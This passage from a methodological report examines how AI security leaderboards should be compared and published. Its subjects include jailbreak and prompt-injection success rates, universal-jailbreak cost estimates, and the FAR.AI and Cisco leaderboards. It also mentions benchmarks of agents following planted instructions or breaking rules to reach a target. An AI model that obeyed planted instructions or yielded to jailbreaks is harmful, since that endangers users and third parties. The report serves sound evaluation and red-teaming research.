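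Some of the savings could pay for a second operator. In the joint test, each institute needed only 360 runs to test three models on 12 scenarios, ten times each. A team that can't afford six harnesses could run two and ask another laboratory to build its own version of the test for a sample of the tasks.

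## What may be published from the results

After a fair test, an evaluator has a score for each model and must decide what to publish. A ranking is only one option, and it needs the most evidence.

| Form | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results | "Attacks succeeded in 24% of cases with A." | The full configuration and a complete record for that model |
| Profile by type of risk | "A resists planted instructions but often leaks data by mistake." | Enough tasks of each type to give each its own margin of error |
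| Groups | "A and B are in the upper group, C and D in the lower." | A shared protocol, and a clear gap between every model in one group and every model in the next |
| Pairwise verdicts | "A resisted more attacks than C. A and B are undecided." | A shared protocol, a margin of error for each gap and a decision rule chosen in advance |
| Full ranking | "A, B, C, D." | A supported verdict for every pair, all on the same measure |

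Results for individual models can be published separately even if the models were tested under different conditions, and listing them alphabetically discourages readers from treating them as a ranking. One model's results can also be informative on their own. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that compares each system's safety in normal use with its safety under jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

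Models cannot always be divided into groups of equal performance. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of cases with model P, 14% with Q and 18% with R, and only gaps above six percentage points count as differences. Q then belongs in the same group as both P and R, but P and R cannot share a group because P is more resistant than R. The evaluator can still publish the three pairwise comparisons, or the ranks each model could hold: first or second for P, any rank for Q, and second or third for R.

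### Deciding one pair at a time

Huang treats each pair of entries on a leaderboard as a separate claim. The evaluator first writes down four things:

- **The target**, meaning the mix of tasks that the score should represent. This can be the benchmark's own mix or, for example, equal weight for each type of task.
- **The label source**, meaning the judge that decides whether a run succeeded.
- **The uncertainty rule**, which sets how to calculate the interval around a gap and whether it must hold for one pair or for many at once.
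- **The decision rule**, which sets the smallest gap that matters. Huang uses two percentage points unless there is a reason to choose another figure.

The pair then gets the first of these five labels that applies:

1. *Unsupported*: one of the entries has no runs on part of the target.
2. *Verifier-sensitive*: experts and an automatic judge pick different winners.
3. *Underpowered*: the interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is below two points.
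4. *Target-sensitive*: changing from the benchmark's mix to the target reverses the order or clearly moves the gap by more than two points.
5. *Stable*: none of these problems applies.

If models A and B from the two-row example had one run each on 100 tasks, their six-point gap would have a margin of about 12 points, so the pair would be underpowered. Running more tasks might show that the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. For example, attacks might succeed against A in 14% of email tasks and 34% of file tasks, and against B in 30% of both. A would lead by six points if the tasks were split evenly, but B would lead if email made up less than 20% of them. B would be the better choice for a company whose agents work almost entirely with files.

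Huang tested the procedure on simulated data with known answers, and it gave the right label in 96% to 100% of trials. The rule is lenient in applying the two-point minimum to the estimated gap and not to its interval. A gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9 could count as stable, although the true difference might be negligible.

The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. Huang reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs graded by experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' grades, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 18% of the runs that the experts had failed, and the order changed because these errors helped some agents more than others.

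The experts' ranking is also uncertain. With three groups of tasks weighted equally, Claude succeeded in 30.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.6%, and the 95% intervals overlap widely. The case therefore shows that the choice of judge can determine which agent tops a leaderboard, but it doesn't establish which agent was better.

The procedure rarely supports a close ranking. Among the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified, Huang found that 39 of the 45 pairs were underpowered, one was target-sensitive and five were stable. Some of those five may be false winners, because 45 comparisons at the 95% level would produce about two even if all the agents were equally good. When Huang used confidence intervals that hold for all 45 pairs at once, no pair had a winner.

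### Comparability before statistics

A gap between two scores can be too large to be chance and still not show which system is better, because the systems may have worked under different conditions. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, check for this before they look at any scores. They study agents that write biomedical literature reviews, not security, and score each report by how closely it agrees with reviews written by people. They compare seven published agents, which form 21 pairs.

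| Analysis | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|
| Sort the scores | 21 |
| Allow for chance | 17 |
| Also allow for similarity between tasks | 16 |
| Also allow for the number of comparisons | 14 |
| Also require comparable conditions | 7 |

The analysis that found a winner in 14 pairs is already more careful than most leaderboards. It ranked the agent LiRA first, but only LiRA received the bibliography of the review that the agents were supposed to match. The comparability test therefore excluded LiRA's five pairs with agents that had to find their own sources. It also excluded all six pairs involving DR-Tulu, which runs on a different language model from the others. Of the ten remaining pairs, seven had a winner and three were undecided. Half of the 14 earlier winners came from excluded pairs.

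Han and colleagues use an invented example to show why more data can't fix such a mismatch. Each writing program's score is the share of the necessary papers it receives, multiplied by 0.8 for the better program and 0.5 for the worse one. If the better program receives 20% of the papers and the worse one receives 40%, they score 0.16 and 0.20, and repeating the test doesn't change that order. If both receive half of the papers, the better program scores 0.40 and the worse one 0.25.

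Under their rule, a winner's lead must exceed the margin for chance plus an upper bound on the effect of unequal conditions. For LiRA's refused pairs, that bound was at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the typical tolerance of 0.21. Calculating such a bound takes strong assumptions, but an evaluator can apply the basic idea without a formula by listing what each system received. Such a list would show that one agent had the bibliography and the others didn't.

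Whether two systems can be compared also depends on the claim. The test excluded DR-Tulu because the question was which agent design works best when all use the same language model. A buyer of finished products could compare it with the others if all received the same sources. Similarly, the ExploitGym results for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can support a comparison of the two combinations of model and harness, but not of the models alone.

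Even after these checks, an evaluation convention can decide which system ranks first. Among the agents that received the sources, AutoSurvey came first when the researchers scored full reports and third when they cut every report to the same length. Its full reports had a median of about 250,000 words, compared with 10,000 to 47,000 for the others. Evaluators have to choose such conventions before seeing the scores.

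### Versions that readers never see

Equal conditions during a test don't reveal how a developer chose its entry. If a developer tests many versions privately and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and published the best.

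The effect can be as large as the gap in the two-row example. Suppose A's developer tries 27 versions on the same 100 attack tasks and submits the one with the lowest measured attack success rate. Every version has a true rate of 30%, the same as B. If the versions' random errors are unrelated, the published version will appear about nine points better than B on average. Similar versions tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces this apparent lead. It would be about seven points if the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.46, and less than three points at 0.92 (calculated with a normal approximation).

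Yang and Chen estimated both correlations for the same family of models, getting 0.46 when they treated the benchmark's questions as independent and 0.92 when they treated questions on the same subject as a block. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for versions that a developer keeps private, so the researchers instead calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand under different assumptions about how similar those versions are.

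Yang and Chen applied this to 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next one down from another provider. The leaderboard covers general knowledge and reasoning rather than security. Even assuming nobody had selected anything, only three of the 394 leads were statistically supported. The top model's lead could withstand 13 to 17 hidden versions under the study's main assumptions, but not 27. They don't claim that any developer on this leaderboard made such a selection.

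On a security benchmark, the hidden versions could also be safety filters or system prompts. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results. The evaluator can also test the chosen version again on new tasks, where its luck on the old ones won't help.

### An order on one benchmark is not an order of security

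Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks ranked them in the same order. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. The researchers found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement among rankings and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

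That result is weaker than it looks. *W* covers only 11 models because one couldn't complete AgentHarm. Ten of the 11 scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them.

The AgentDojo scores are also suspicious. They imply that every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Hofer and colleagues measured a rate of about 5% against GPT-5 on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues calculated the rate as one minus a "security" value. If that value already counted successful attacks, the whole column is reversed. Li and colleagues argue that the scores are genuine because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and because the models ranked in a similar order in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scale were reversed.

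The published scores give a *W* of 0.19 after a correction for ties, which is still no evidence of agreement (p = 0.67). With the AgentDojo column reversed, *W* rises to 0.56 (p = 0.01), which would be moderate agreement. Until somebody checks the direction of the AgentDojo scale, the study is poor evidence that safety rankings are unrelated.

A cleaner example is Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Single prompts succeeded in 2.7% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 34.1% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In conversations, attacks succeeded in 24.7% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 7.9% against Nova 2 Lite.

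GPT-5.4 did better against one kind of attack and Nova 2 Lite against the other. The published margins of error for conversations are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the attacks were independent, although about five on average came from each conversation. The correct margins could be up to about twice as wide, but that isn't enough to explain the reversal.

Neither model is more secure overall, and perfectly equal test conditions wouldn't change that. Ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of attack matters. A profile by type of risk leaves that decision to the reader, who knows which attacks to expect.

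### The case for publishing a ranking

An evaluator who publishes only "undecided" withholds useful information from buyers, who can't wait for perfect evidence. Suppose models A and B cost the same and a buyer knows only that attacks succeeded in 24% of cases with A and 30% with B, in one run of 100 tasks each. If the buyer had no earlier reason to prefer either, the probability that A has the lower true attack success rate on such tasks is about 83%. The buyer should choose A, even though the difference is far from statistically significant.

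Regulators have a similar need for public comparisons. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that US guidance and the EU's AI Act call for testing models against attacks but don't specify which attacks or how many turns. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang of Cisco urges buyers and regulators to ask how secure a model is before they trust it. Public comparisons give them this information, which few could produce themselves.

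Without comparisons between competing models, developers' own claims go unchallenged, as FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their previous one, which shows progress but not how the model compares with its competitors. FAR.AI also hopes that publicity will make developers compete on security. That is plausible, because FAR.AI found only weaknesses for which defences already exist, so a developer with a bad result could act on it.

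These are strong reasons to publish comparable results quickly, but they don't require a full ranking. A buyer who sees both rates and the margin can still choose A and also see that the evidence doesn't justify paying twice as much for it. Developers in the lower of two groups face public pressure whatever their exact rank. If the order within a group is mostly luck, publishing it may reward a developer that has improved nothing.

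One remaining practical argument for ranking is that journalists and competitors will sort any table of scores, possibly less carefully than the evaluator would. An evaluator can reduce this risk by printing the scores alongside the groups or verdicts that the data support.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard in July 2026 with four models, which it says it tested under identical conditions. It generated attacks with one toolkit and estimated how much an attacker using that toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

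| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 |

FAR.AI kept the attacks, the definition of success and the cost calculation the same. It let the safeguards differ because it set out to measure them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the project as a test of the safeguards that developers ship. The results therefore describe products as they were on a particular date, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's own refusals from that of the filters around it.

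The results clearly separate the models into two groups, because even the smallest cost gap between the groups is about fiftyfold. They do not establish an order between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the other two models holds for an attacker who uses this toolkit with little effort. FAR.AI reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker might find a different order.

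FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, the list of attacks that it expects every leading model to withstand, is based entirely on defences that some developers already use. If Anthropic and OpenAI are among those developers, their models had an advantage in this test. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that finding no universal jailbreak in a model does not certify it as secure.

The leaderboard is more useful to the public and governments than to a company choosing an office agent, because it measures how much models help with weapons and cyberattacks, not how well they resist planted instructions. For governments, the pass/fail standard may be more useful than the ranking. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that a model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that its competitors already have. A public buyer can reject a model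 for that reason without knowing its rank.

### Cisco's leaderboard

Cisco's leaderboard is for organisations that choose or deploy models. In their launch post, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco tests base models without additional guardrails and bases half the score on resistance to single prompts and half on resistance in conversations. Scores of 85% or more count as excellent, 70% to 84% as good, 50% to 69% as fair and anything lower as poor.

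In the underlying report, each of the 15 models received 2,006 single prompts from a fixed set. Testing without added guardrails also makes the conditions more alike, but some cloud providers have filters that Cisco can't switch off, so a score may reflect the model alone or the model with a filter. Conley and Chang used the existing verdict on each attack without judging it again, and they warn that new runs or more attacks could change the order.

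The choice of equal weighting affects the ranking. Applied to the report's figures, the formula gives GPT-5.4 86% (excellent) and Nova 2 Lite 79% (good). If conversations counted for more than about 65% of the score, Nova 2 Lite would lead. A company whose chatbot has long conversations with strangers might well prefer that weighting. Cisco publishes the separate results for each model, so such a company can calculate its own score.

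The bands have fixed boundaries, so they don't group models whose results are statistically indistinguishable. A model with 84% and one with 85% get different labels even if chance explains the difference, while models with 70% and 84% get the same label. In its disclaimer, Cisco tells users to assess for themselves whether a model is adequate for them.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject. SiliconANGLE reports that the findings are meant to inform Cisco's AI Defense product, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that protection has to move outside the model. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but buyers should know that the publisher sells this kind of protection.

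### Rewriting "B is less secure than A"

For the hypothetical leaderboard, the claim that "B is less secure" should instead name the tested system, including its harness and settings, and state the event that the evaluator counted. It should be in the past tense, since the test covers one version in one period, and include a margin of error for the comparison.

If the figures come from one run of 100 prompt-injection tasks in a shared harness, the evaluator can write:

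> In one run of 100 prompt-injection tasks, attacks succeeded 24 times with model A and 30 times with model B. Both models ran in harness X with the same settings. The six-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the test does not establish which model is easier to attack in this way.

Results for each task might support a stronger claim. If all 24 attacks that worked on A also worked on B, and six others worked only on B, the last sentence could become: "On tasks of this kind in harness X, attacks succeeded more often with B than with A (p = 0.03)." To claim that A *resisted* more attacks, the evaluator would also need to show that A could do the harmless versions of the tasks.
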